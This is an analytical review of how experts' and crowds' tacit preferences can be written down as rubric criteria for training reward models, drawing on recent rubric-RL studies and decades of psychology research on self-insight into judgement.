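Rezaei and colleagues trained a small model this way, starting from human-written rubrics. They then graded it on new prompts using only human-written criteria, so the added criteria could not inflate the result. Compared with training on the human rubrics alone, scores rose from 61.0 to 63.2 on general prompts and from 39.2 to 41.5 on science prompts. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a judge model compares answers, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. With a correction for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may account for much of that gain.

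When o3-mini was given one answer at a time instead of a pair to compare, the scores on human-written criteria were almost as high, at 62.9 and 40.9. Comparing pairs helped more on AlpacaEval, where using single answers gave a win rate of 48.1%.

Rezaei and colleagues also argue formally that if the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a correct criterion therefore tightens the limit on the error. This is reassuring when criteria have been overlooked, but less so for tacit preferences, because a preference that nobody can turn into a yes-or-no question cannot be a term in the sum.

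A bigger drawback is that no person makes these comparisons. People wrote the original rubrics, but o3-mini determines which further differences matter and by how much. A designer who wants criteria that reflect her tacit preferences has to start from her own choices.

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) starts from recorded preferences instead. For each pair of answers, a language model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how much each one raises or lowers a judge model's confidence in the preferred answer. They keep the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one. They use these to train one model to write helpful rubrics and a judge model to recognise and ignore misleading ones.

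### Distilling expert grades

Experts can provide more than a bare choice. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), at the investment company Vanguard, used experts' grades and explanations to train a model that rewrites questions as search queries. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries from 0 to 2, depending on whether the documents that the search found answered the question. They explained each grade by also scoring the query on four qualities: keeping the meaning of the question, naming the people, places and dates involved, being specific, and being cleanly written.
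2. The researchers turned the four qualities into instructions for a judge model, with weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15 that came from the experts.
3. They checked that the judge model's scores separated strong queries from weak ones and ranked them in the experts' order.
4. They trained the model on a mixture of the rubric score and an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

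Searching with the original question found an answer in the top three documents 71.9% of the time. Training on the automatic measure alone left this figure unchanged, and adding the rubric raised it to 74.0%. The paper's headline gain of 6 points is relative to training with a hit-or-miss reward, which did worse than using the original question.

The extra two points seem to come from the content of the criteria. The training algorithm compares eight rewrites of each question and learns nothing if all eight get the same score. Scores differed for about 41% of questions with the automatic measure alone and about 44% with the rubric added, so the rubric made the reward only slightly finer. The rubric also helped when the researchers changed the target. A model trained on the automatic measure to get an answer into the top ten documents got it into the top three 69.0% of the time, compared with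 about 73.6% for the models trained with the rubric.

The check against the experts' ranking bears most directly on tacit preferences, but it is the weakest part of the study. Bansal and colleagues call the experts' grades held-out, but the same 100 queries supplied examples for the judge model's instructions. They could have written the rubric from 70 of the grades and tested it on the other 30 without taking more of the experts' time. The paper also gives no figure for how well the two rankings agreed. The questions came from a general dataset and were not about investment, so it is still unknown whether a financial specialist's judgement would fit into four criteria.

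### Criteria that change during grading

These methods work best if a person's standards stay the same while someone extracts them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) found that these standards often change. They built a tool that helps people write criteria for a language model's outputs and grade the outputs themselves. People needed criteria to grade, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, which Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira call criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a person had seen.

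MYCIN's experts likewise revised their rules as new cases exposed mistakes, so a rubric that an expert writes before seeing any answers is a first draft.

It is less clear whether the underlying preference also changes when criteria drift. Suppose a physician has graded twenty answers and now adds the criterion "does not bury the warning". She may have cared about this all along and only just found the words, in which case her earlier grades will already be lower for answers with buried warnings. Or the twentieth answer may have been so bad that she started to care, in which case her earlier grades won't fit the new criterion and she will want to change them. Having her regrade a few early answers without seeing the old grades would help show which happened. If her standard has changed, a reward fitted to all twenty grades mixes an old preference with a new one.

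### Written values in the Model Spec

If people discover criteria as they meet new cases, no list will be complete when a model goes into use. OpenAI's answer is to write down general values and have the model apply them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

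The revised Model Spec is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms. The Spec can't list all those norms, and many of them are what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. OpenAI relies on the model having learned them, just as a designer who asks a judge model for "comfortable room" relies on it knowing what that means. A new section on context explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, so evidence about a particular person can fill in what the written values leave open. OpenAI kept firm safety boundaries but removed much of the detailed guidance on style, which makes sense if people recognise style more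 easily than they describe it.

The Spec also contains worked examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one, which he thought solid, but complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach what to do in difficult cases. Comparisons can have the same problem. If one trip is faster and also gives the cyclist more room, everyone will prefer it, and that choice fits any positive value of w. An example shows how to weigh two values only if they favor different options.

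### Explanation or rationalisation

Criteria extracted from choices after the fact may be rationalisations, since a clever enough person or language model can find a respectable reason for almost any choice. A criterion can also fit the choices by chance. One that picks between two answers at random has a 1 in 16 chance of agreeing with four choices in a row, so among 16 such criteria, one on average will agree with all four and seem to explain them.

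The usual solution is to test the criteria on new choices. A criterion that fit the earlier choices only by luck has less than one chance in a thousand of getting the next ten right. Ali and colleagues tested their score this way on 15 extra choices, though it had only one number to fit, which already left little room for luck.

Kawabata and Sugawara provide a stronger test, because their criteria are free text. In a preliminary experiment, GPT-5 sorted rubrics into good and bad, partly by how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the other one. On 300 pairs, the good rubrics raised one judge model's accuracy from 61.0% to 74.7%, and the bad ones lowered it to 49.3%. The improvement is partly circular, since GPT-5 picked the rubrics knowing the right answer. Their finished system judged new pairs without that knowledge. Across four benchmarks, it was still more accurate than judge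 models trained on the same preferences without rubrics, by 3.3 percentage points with one base model and 3.8 with another, so some of what it learned from old choices evidently carried over to new ones.

A criterion can pass this test and still be a rationalisation. Suppose a physician says she prefers answers that cite guidelines, when she is really responding to their cautious tone. If most answers that cite guidelines are also cautious, her stated criterion will predict her new choices well, and using it to grade similar answers will do no harm. Using it as a reward is dangerous, because an agent can learn to cite guidelines while giving reckless advice. Alice's robot had the same problem with two sensors that agreed until it left the training map. The new choices should therefore include pairs that distinguish the stated criterion from the most likely alternative, such as a cautious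 answer with no citations and a reckless answer with several.

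## Whether experts know what they judge by

Physicians and lawyers can write criteria that their colleagues accept, but they may not judge actual answers by those criteria. Psychologists have studied this gap since the 1960s and have tested three abilities, and an expert can have one without the others. For example, a driving instructor who grades her pupils' trips may be able to name the cues she uses, meaning the features of a trip that affect her grade, such as the gap a pupil leaves when passing a cyclist. She may be able to state how much weight she gives each cue. And if an analyst worked out her weights from her grades, she might recognise them among those of other instructors, even if she couldn't have stated them. Naming the cues matters most to a reward designer, because the designer can estimate missing weights from a few comparisons.

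### Naming the cues

*Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) repeats a story about a radiologist famous for his diagnoses. When someone asked why he thought a shadow on an X-ray was a secondary tumour, he replied, "Because it looks like it!" Slovic contrasts him with the expert who lists dozens of factors, each with an elaborate rationale, but may not be describing how he really judges.

The best-known evidence for Slovic's suspicion is in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

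Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The result also does little to weaken the case for written criteria. Nobody wants a reward that favours whatever is on the right, so criteria that leave position out are an improvement on the shoppers' actual choices.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows is more relevant to rewards because some of its cues were reasonable things to judge by. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated her on four qualities and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. The researchers calculated the true effects by comparing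 ratings of different versions of the file. They also asked outsiders who hadn't read the file to guess how such facts would affect their own judgment. The table shows the correlations.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

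Readers knew what had shaped their view of the applicant's intelligence but had almost no idea what had shaped their other judgements of the applicant. The outsiders made nearly the same guesses, including the wrong ones. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by asking what would plausibly cause it, drawing on theories they share with everyone around them. These theories are accurate for intelligence because the culture has clear ideas about what shows it.

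Each of these correlations is calculated from only five averages, so the low ones are imprecise. Critics who reanalysed the data found that readers did have some access to their own reasoning. Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right about where explanations come from, a criterion that an expert remembers from a textbook can still be useful in a reward.

People also leave out cues that they accept once they see them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to list what they wanted from important decisions. In three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives that they later identified as relevant to them, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had named. A case study of strategic planning at a high-tech firm gave the same result. Some of the gap may be an illusion, since an objective like "opportunities to learn" looks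 relevant to almost anyone, and endorsing an objective is weaker evidence that a person judges by it than making a choice based on it.

In a follow-up, *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people omitted objectives because they considered too few kinds and didn't think hard enough about each kind. People listed more objectives, of the same quality, when they were given the names of categories. They also did so when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. The missing preferences were unspoken rather than tacit, since people could state them with so little help.

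Experts can leave out even more when they teach. Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and compared what they said with a full list of steps. On average, the surgeons omitted 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. The usual explanation is that practice makes a step automatic, so the surgeon stops attending to it, much as Polanyi described.

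The researchers recovered some of this knowledge through cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews that draw out steps an expert no longer thinks to mention. An interviewer takes the expert through a procedure or a real case and asks what she noticed and decided, what alternatives she considered and what would have changed her mind. The surgeons described 44% of the steps before the interviewer prompted them and 66% afterwards. The full list also came from such interviews, so another surgeon could state any step that one omitted. A designer who interviewed only one surgeon would still have missed about a third of the steps.

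Occasionally most of a skill depends on one cue. Professional chick sexers separate day-old males from females at about 1,000 birds an hour, and people long assumed that this took years to learn. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) worked with a sexer who had decades of experience and wrote a short instruction that told readers where to look and explained that a convex structure there means a male and a flat or concave one means a female. Before reading it, novices judged 18 photographs only slightly better than chance. Afterwards they did about as well as a group of professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy across the photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which means they now found largely the same photographs difficult.

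The photographs left out much of the job, such as holding the bird and exposing the right spot within a second. But a few sentences were enough to teach the visual judgement, which had seemed a perfect example of tacit knowledge.

### Stating the weights

Slovic's own study is one of the clearest tests of whether experts know how much weight they give each fact. He recruited two young stockbrokers. One, Broker A, chose 11 facts from standard company reports that he would need to judge a stock, such as its dividend yield and the trend in its profit margin. Slovic gave each fact two values, such as high or low, and combined them into 128 imaginary companies. Both brokers then spent about ten hours rating how strongly they would recommend buying each company's shares. Because Slovic had chosen the combinations carefully, he could calculate how much each fact moved a broker's ratings.

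Broker A had given an elaborate reason for including every fact, yet several of the facts made no significant difference to his ratings. But when Slovic asked him to divide 100 points among the 11 facts by importance, his answer was extremely close to the calculated weights. Broker B's answer was less accurate. The two men thought they chose stocks in much the same way, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32.

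Even the conclusion about Broker A depends on how his weights are calculated. His answer matched a measure of how far each fact shifted his average rating. It differed greatly from another standard measure, which squares that shift and so exaggerates the most important facts. Slovic suggested that the first measure is better if experts ought to have some insight into their own weights, but that reasoning is circular when the question is whether they have any. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes all such tests as comparisons between two reconstructions of a judge's policy, one statistical and one in the judge's own words. When the two disagree, the statistical one may be wrong.

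In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the studies of this kind, most of which tested clinical psychologists or stockbrokers, and found serious discrepancies between stated and calculated weights. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck by the fact that almost all the studies showed some agreement, since they had found hardly any other evidence of accurate self-report. They attributed the agreement to training. Clinicians learn in class that a high score on a schizophrenia scale points to severe illness, so they could probably have written down reasonable weights before seeing any patients. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers and car mechanics to do well for the same reason.

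They also proposed a control in which a stockbroker states his own weights and guesses those of the broker beside him. If his guess about his neighbour matches his own calculated weights as well as his stated weights do, he is reciting the rules of his trade and has shown no special insight into himself. His stated weights would still serve a reward designer well, as long as he follows the rules he recites.

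Agreement between stated weights and choices is usually moderate. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports typical correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 between weights obtained by different methods. In a recent and much more careful test, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had ordinary Americans make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each with nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights calculated from their choices was higher, at 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in a repeat with different choices. When people chose between real films, it was 0.57.

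Only 40% of these participants added up all the attributes, although older studies had assumed that everyone does. The others used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. If an analyst fits the wrong kind of model to a person's choices, that person's accurate report may look false. About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding these people lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82.

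Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Each outsider saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. The participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights for homes as the outsiders' descriptions did, and five times as much for films. People therefore knew something about their choices that outsiders couldn't work out by watching them. The 147 decision scientists asked to predict the participants' accuracy had expected less, with an average predicted correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

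Writing a rubric is harder than this task, because the researchers supplied the attributes and told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose. Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and participants' ratings of their own introspective ability didn't predict it. To find the experts with good insight, a designer therefore has to compare their stated weights with their choices rather than rely on their self-ratings.

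### A model of the clinician

An analyst can work from an expert's judgements alone, without asking the expert questions. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did this with 29 clinical psychologists and the results of 861 psychiatric patients on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The patients had already been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each clinician rated how psychotic each patient seemed from the questionnaire scores alone. For each clinician, Goldberg then found the weighted sum of 11 scores that best reproduced the ratings, without using the diagnoses.

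The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical weighted sum had a correlation of 0.31. For 86% of the clinicians, the sum that imitated their ratings was more accurate than they were. When Goldberg derived the weights from a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, this was still true for 72% of the clinicians.

A formula from earlier research on judgement explains how a copy can beat the original:

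clinician's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and G measures how closely the clinician's own weighted sum agrees with it. Rₛ measures how closely the clinician's ratings follow his own sum, and C measures how accurate his departures from it are. For the typical clinician, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08, so the first term is about 0.24 and the second about 0.05. When the clinician's sum is used in place of his ratings, Rₛ is 1, so the second term is zero and the score is G·Rₑ, or 0.31.

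The clinicians gained about 0.05 from what the sum missed and lost about 0.07 by departing from it. The gain is a rough estimate of the skill that a simple set of weights doesn't capture. Some of that skill may be tacit, and some may be rules a clinician could state for combining scores. The loss comes mostly from inconsistency. Goldberg mentions boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which lead a clinician to rate the same profile differently on different days.

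Goldberg didn't ask the clinicians how they judged, so his study isn't direct evidence that they didn't know. It does challenge their belief that psychosis shows up in complicated patterns across the scores, because a plain sum did slightly better than people looking for such patterns. Things that seem hard to put into words may sometimes be simpler than experts suppose.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians raised the correlation to 0.35, and replacing this average with a weighted sum did not improve it. A designer with judgements from many experts may therefore gain little accuracy by modelling them, though the model would be cheaper to run.

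The sums had not necessarily captured the clinicians' expertise. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argues that even linear models with random weights outperform real judges, provided that each cue counts in the right direction. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes how equal weights were used to decide which bullets the Denver police should use. If Dawes is right, much of the useful expertise lies in knowing which cues to look at and in which direction each one counts. MYCIN's developers had likewise found that the exact strength of a rule made little difference.

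This reassurance is limited when the weights are used as a reward, because an error that makes little difference across 861 ordinary patients could have a large effect after an agent's long search for high scores.

### Recognising one's own policy

People who state their weights inaccurately may still recognise them. Reilly and Doherty (1992) tested this in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. They calculated each student's weights from a series of judgements, then asked the student to pick out their own set from among other people's. Many more students succeeded than would have by guessing, although earlier research had suggested that people have little insight into their weights. Some of that apparent lack of insight may come from the difficulty of turning a feeling of importance into numbers.

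*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* repeated the test with experts, asking 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policy from sets that also included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at identifying the policy they had stated themselves than the one researchers had calculated from their decisions. This suggests that a doctor's own description of her policy has no more authority, even for her, than an analyst's summary of her decisions, though it doesn't mean that the doctors recognised neither.

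Recognition is useful because it lets an analyst write the first draft of a rubric and the expert correct it. In studies of judgement, researchers often show participants how much weight they have actually been giving each factor. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) report that this helps people learn complex judgement tasks much more than telling them the right answers does. A designer could do the same with a draft rubric by fitting weights to a physician's grades, showing the physician those weights and asking what looks wrong.

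Broker A's ratings showed that he preferred a high dividend yield when a company's profit margin was falling and a low yield when the margin was rising. Slovic showed him a graph of this pattern and asked him to explain it. He answered that a high dividend compensates the investor when earnings look poor, whereas a company with good prospects usually keeps its money to pay for growth. The pattern and his reason for it could go straight into a rubric as a conditional criterion.

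The reason might be a rationalisation, since a broker who knows finance could probably have explained the opposite pattern too. But Slovic already knew that the pattern was in A's ratings, so the criterion would be accurate even if the explanation were invented. Two other patterns, both about how to read price trends given the number of shares traded, were almost identical in both brokers' ratings. These patterns matched a rule of the trade, since financial analysts often say that price changes mean little without the volume of sales.

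### When giving reasons changes the judgement

Asking people to explain a preference can change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991) had college students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Some students just rated the jams, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the tasters' rankings. The average correlation was 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

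Wilson and Schooler argue that the students chose reasons that were easy to put into words, such as whether a jam was chunky, and then rated the jams to match. The written criteria had replaced the preference they were supposed to describe. The students who gave reasons would have produced consistent comparisons that a reward model could learn from, but the model would have learned a different preference from the one they started with.

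A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues (1993) partly answers the objection that there is nothing wrong with disagreeing with *Consumer Reports* about jam. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice some weeks later. So the analysis had led at least some of them to choose a poster they liked less.

The trained tasters don't seem to have this problem, though the jam study did not test them. Melcher and Schooler (1996) tested people who rarely drank wine, regular drinkers with no training, and trained experts. Everyone tasted a red wine. Some then described it while others did an unrelated task, and all tried to pick it out from several wines. Describing the wine made the untrained regular drinkers worse at recognising it but did not impair recognition in the other two groups.

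Melcher and Schooler think the regular drinkers had developed a palate but not the vocabulary to describe what they tasted, so their descriptions were poorer than their memories and interfered with them. They think the rare drinkers had little of either, while the experts had both. This is good evidence that training can help people describe what they perceive more accurately, but the study measured memory for a taste, and a person may remember a wine perfectly without being able to say why she prefers it. In 2014, a large group of laboratories confirmed that describing a face can also make it harder to recognise afterwards.

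Designers should ask untrained people to choose before asking for their reasons, because giving reasons first may distort the preference the designers want to study. This order matters less with trained experts, but it takes almost no extra effort.

### Reliable intuition without words

Expert judgement isn't always worth copying. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who rely on it, but Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Fire commanders and experienced nurses can meet these conditions, but people who pick individual stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally can't, even when they feel confident.

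An expert can meet both conditions and still be unable to explain her judgments. Kahneman and Klein cite a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Interviewers used cognitive task analysis to go through particular cases with them and identified a set of cues. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

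Conversely, a stock-picker can state his criteria fluently, and a judge model could apply them consistently, even though they don't predict which shares will rise. Slovic's brokers may well have been in this position. He studied how they formed their recommendations but could not check whether the recommendations were any good, because the companies were imaginary. A designer can use a broker's criteria alone if the agent only has to write reports the broker would approve of, but also needs data on how shares performed if the agent has to pick profitable ones.

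### Which experts support the reply

The reply that trained experts can state their criteria is strongest for professions that teach explicit rules and correct people who break them. Training in diagnosis, finance and wine tasting taught experts both the cues and the words for them, which probably explains why clinicians and brokers can report at least roughly how much weight they give each cue. Lawyers are probably similar, though none of these studies tested them. The experts who wrote HealthBench and PRBench also come from such professions, so their success in writing criteria is roughly what one would expect from this evidence.

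Evidence from experts who learned mainly by doing supports a more limited version of the reply. The surgeons, nurses and chick sexer had knowledge that could be written down, but they did not write it down unaided. Interviewers went through cases with the nurses and surgeons, much as MYCIN's knowledge engineers had done with experts in infectious diseases. Two psychologists wrote the instructions for sexing chicks, and Goldberg derived his clinicians' weights without asking them anything. An analyst may therefore supply most of the words in a good rubric, and a company that only asks experts to write down what they want should expect omissions.

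The dispute is therefore partly about method. A nurse may be unable to state her criteria even though they can be stated. The argument against hand-written rewards is strongest when the designer relies on what an expert can say in one sitting, and weaker when an analyst can watch her work, calculate what affects her choices and show her the results. But the analyst's method uses her choices as evidence, so the reward it produces is only partly hand-written.

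These studies also tend to use cases that are easy to describe. Slovic and Goldberg gave their experts 11 pieces of information about each company or patient, and Morris and colleagues used nine attributes. Chick sexing has a single right answer for every bird. To reduce a short story or a legal argument to 11 numbers, someone must first decide which features count, and most of the tacit judgement may lie in that decision.

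## How much of people's judgement written criteria capture

Spangher and colleagues measured how well written criteria predict people's preferences among whole texts, such as short stories, proofs, jokes and news articles, rather than short lists of facts. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts from mathematics, coding, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. It includes 317 million judgements, but only about 16 million are individual decisions, reviews or votes. The rest are totals, such as the number of likes a post received.

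The researchers collected choices that people had already made rather than asking anyone for ratings. This avoids the problem in the jam experiment, where explaining a preference changed it. Some choices were made by gatekeepers, as when a conference accepts a paper. Others were made by experts, as in a list of the year's best stories, or by a crowd that voted. Such records are imperfect evidence of taste. Citations partly measure attention, for example, and a software maintainer may accept a patch because it suits the week's priorities.

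### Programs, criteria and choices

The researchers defined 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which stories readers of a Reddit writing forum will vote for. They tried to predict people's choices in three ways:

1. **Programs only.** Each program checks something definite, such as whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
2. **Programs and written criteria.** A judge model reads each text and scores it on criteria such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning".
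3. **A full model.** A language model trains directly on the texts and people's choices. One version also sees the scores from the programs and criteria, and the researchers report whichever version does better.

The researchers generated the criteria with four automatic methods. In one, they showed a language model some texts, told it which ones people preferred, and asked what might explain the difference. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

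The second method learns from people's choices how to combine the scores. This gives written criteria an advantage, because a designer who writes a rubric by hand would have to set the weights herself. If the full model still predicts better, the reason can't be that the weights are hard to state.

The measure of success is AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus that of the written criteria. To compare tasks, the researchers calculate how much of the predictable preference the criteria capture:

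share captured = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For the Reddit stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%.

### Estimating the missing criteria

A gap could simply mean that the search missed some good criteria. To estimate how much these might add, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If 37% of the criteria proposed in the last round of searching are new, there is roughly a 37% chance that the next proposal will be new too. Call this chance μ, and let G be the AUC that the search has gained so far. Then

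value of missing criteria ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ)

This assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. For the stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the missing criteria should add at most 0.009. That would raise the criteria's score to 0.674, still far below 0.792. A single overlooked criterion could close the gap only if it added at least 22 times as much as the best whole round of searching.

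To test the formula, the researchers cut their searches short at 30 points and compared each estimated limit with what the later rounds found. The results in the appendix show that the limit held at 18 of the 30 points, although a footnote says it held at all of them. It held at 13 of 16 points from the third round onwards but only 5 of 14 before that, so it is a reasonable guide only for long searches. On four tasks, including predicting the BBC's most-read articles, the estimate was large enough to close the gap entirely, so those gaps may only reflect an unfinished search.

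The criteria could also be good but badly worded, or the judge model could be too weak to apply them. Rewording the criteria for each judge added at most 0.05 to the AUC, and switching judges changed it by at most 0.031. Neither would close the gap for the stories, but either could close many of the smaller gaps.

### Removing misleading cues

The full model might also predict choices from something unrelated to quality. On a question-and-answer site, for example, the answer that appears first may get more votes because more people see it. Spangher and colleagues checked for such cues in three ways. They scrambled the words of each text to see whether a criterion still predicted choices, which would mean it was measuring something like length or vocabulary. They compared texts that shared a suspected cue, such as the year of posting, to see whether the criterion was still predictive. Finally,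 they asked a language model whether the criterion measured the quality of the work or just its circumstances.

To check their tests, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. They then wrote a criterion that disguised the mark as a matter of craft, "typographic closure after the punchline", and the tests detected it.

The researchers removed some cues from the texts, compared texts that matched on others, and subtracted the predictable effect of the rest from the full model's scores. For the stories, subtracting the effect of 70 cues lowered the full model's figure from 0.792 to 0.737. For citations of academic papers, subtracting the effect of 57 cues lowered it from 0.884 to 0.773. Both lowered figures are still above those for the written criteria, but this was true of only three of the thirteen tasks tested this way, and on the third task the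 difference was within the noise.

The researchers reply that subtraction is too harsh because a cue can be part of quality, as when a story is better partly because it is longer. They prefer to measure how much the full model adds once the criteria and the cues are both available, and for the stories it added 0.099. This seems a fair defence for the stories, but the headline percentages use the full model's score before subtraction. With the lower scores, the criteria would capture about 70% of the predictable preference for stories and 82% for citations, compared with 57% and 58% in the paper. The true shares probably lie in between, since this calculation lowers the full model's score but not the criteria's.

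### Results by field

Of the 42 tasks, 28 had all the models needed to calculate a gap. The table shows nine of them.

| What people chose | Criteria (AUC) | Full model (AUC) | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories for a homepage | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |
| Accepted answers on a mathematics site | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Public comments that a US agency answered | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Jokes, by Reddit votes | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
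| Papers for a conference talk or "spotlight" | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Papers to accept at a conference | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Papers to cite | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Stories, by Reddit votes | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Very short stories for an annual best-of list | 0.605 | 0.593 | No gap |

In a comparison of 19 tasks, written criteria missed on average 39% of the predictable preference in both peer review and creative writing, but only 11% to 15% in the other fields. Specialised vocabulary doesn't explain the difference, since the criteria missed one of the smallest shares in mathematics, which has the most jargon, and one of the largest in fiction, which has the least.

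Written criteria captured 85% of the predictable preference for jokes, which surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programs captured only about 30% across the humour tasks. One of the strongest criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal, which comedians teach. Another, "virality/shareability", mostly restates the outcome, because a judge model that scores a joke for shareability is close to guessing how many votes it will get.

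Written criteria also missed part of people's judgement in fields that seem to have definite right answers. On the mathematics site, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer a questioner would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Criteria such as whether every inference is warranted predicted this better, with an AUC of about 0.65.

### Experts and crowds

Written criteria captured the most of people's judgement when experts selected a few works from many, and the least when a crowd voted. Spangher and colleagues suggest that people who select works have to defend their choices, which favours reasons they can state. Gaps between the criteria and people's judgements also tended to be wider when more people took part, with a correlation of 0.46. The researchers connect this with Collins's view that some knowledge belongs to a community.

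The best-of list is a weak example of this pattern. Its criteria had an AUC of 0.605 and the full model did slightly worse, so neither predicted the editor's choices well. The full model also had only 1,568 stories to learn from, compared with about 96,000 for the Reddit votes. On one mathematics task, the full model's advantage after allowing for misleading cues was undetectable with an eighth of the data but appeared with more. A larger collection of best-of stories might also reveal a gap.

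Peer review seems to offer a cleaner comparison, because all three kinds of judgement concern research papers. The shares fall in the expected order: 64% for talk and spotlight selections (which the researchers call prizes), 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. But the differences are small, and only the gap for citations passes the researchers' checks. Adding missing criteria could close the gap for talks and spotlights, and the gap for acceptance disappears when the misleading cues are subtracted.

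The correlation with the number of judges is also tentative. The researchers found it in a wider screen of about forty properties of the fields, and they warn that no single result would survive a correction for so many comparisons. Expert selections may well be easier to put into words than crowd votes, but these data don't establish how much easier.

A group's judgement can also look tacit when its members simply disagree. For posts that moderators removed from four Reddit communities, a shared set of criteria reached 0.606 and the full model 0.889. In the books community alone, the criteria reached 0.837. Much of the apparent gap probably came from combining communities with different rules, each of which could be put into words. Combining different groups doesn't explain the gap for the stories, which stayed almost the same when the criteria were fitted separately to different kinds of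 story.

### What the percentages measure

A share of 57% doesn't mean that readers could explain 57% of their taste. It compares two predictors, and each has its own limits.

The criteria came from algorithms and existing guidance. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows a field's practice might state criteria the algorithms missed. "Articulable" here means that a judge model can use the written criteria, so a better model could capture more of people's judgement from the same wording.

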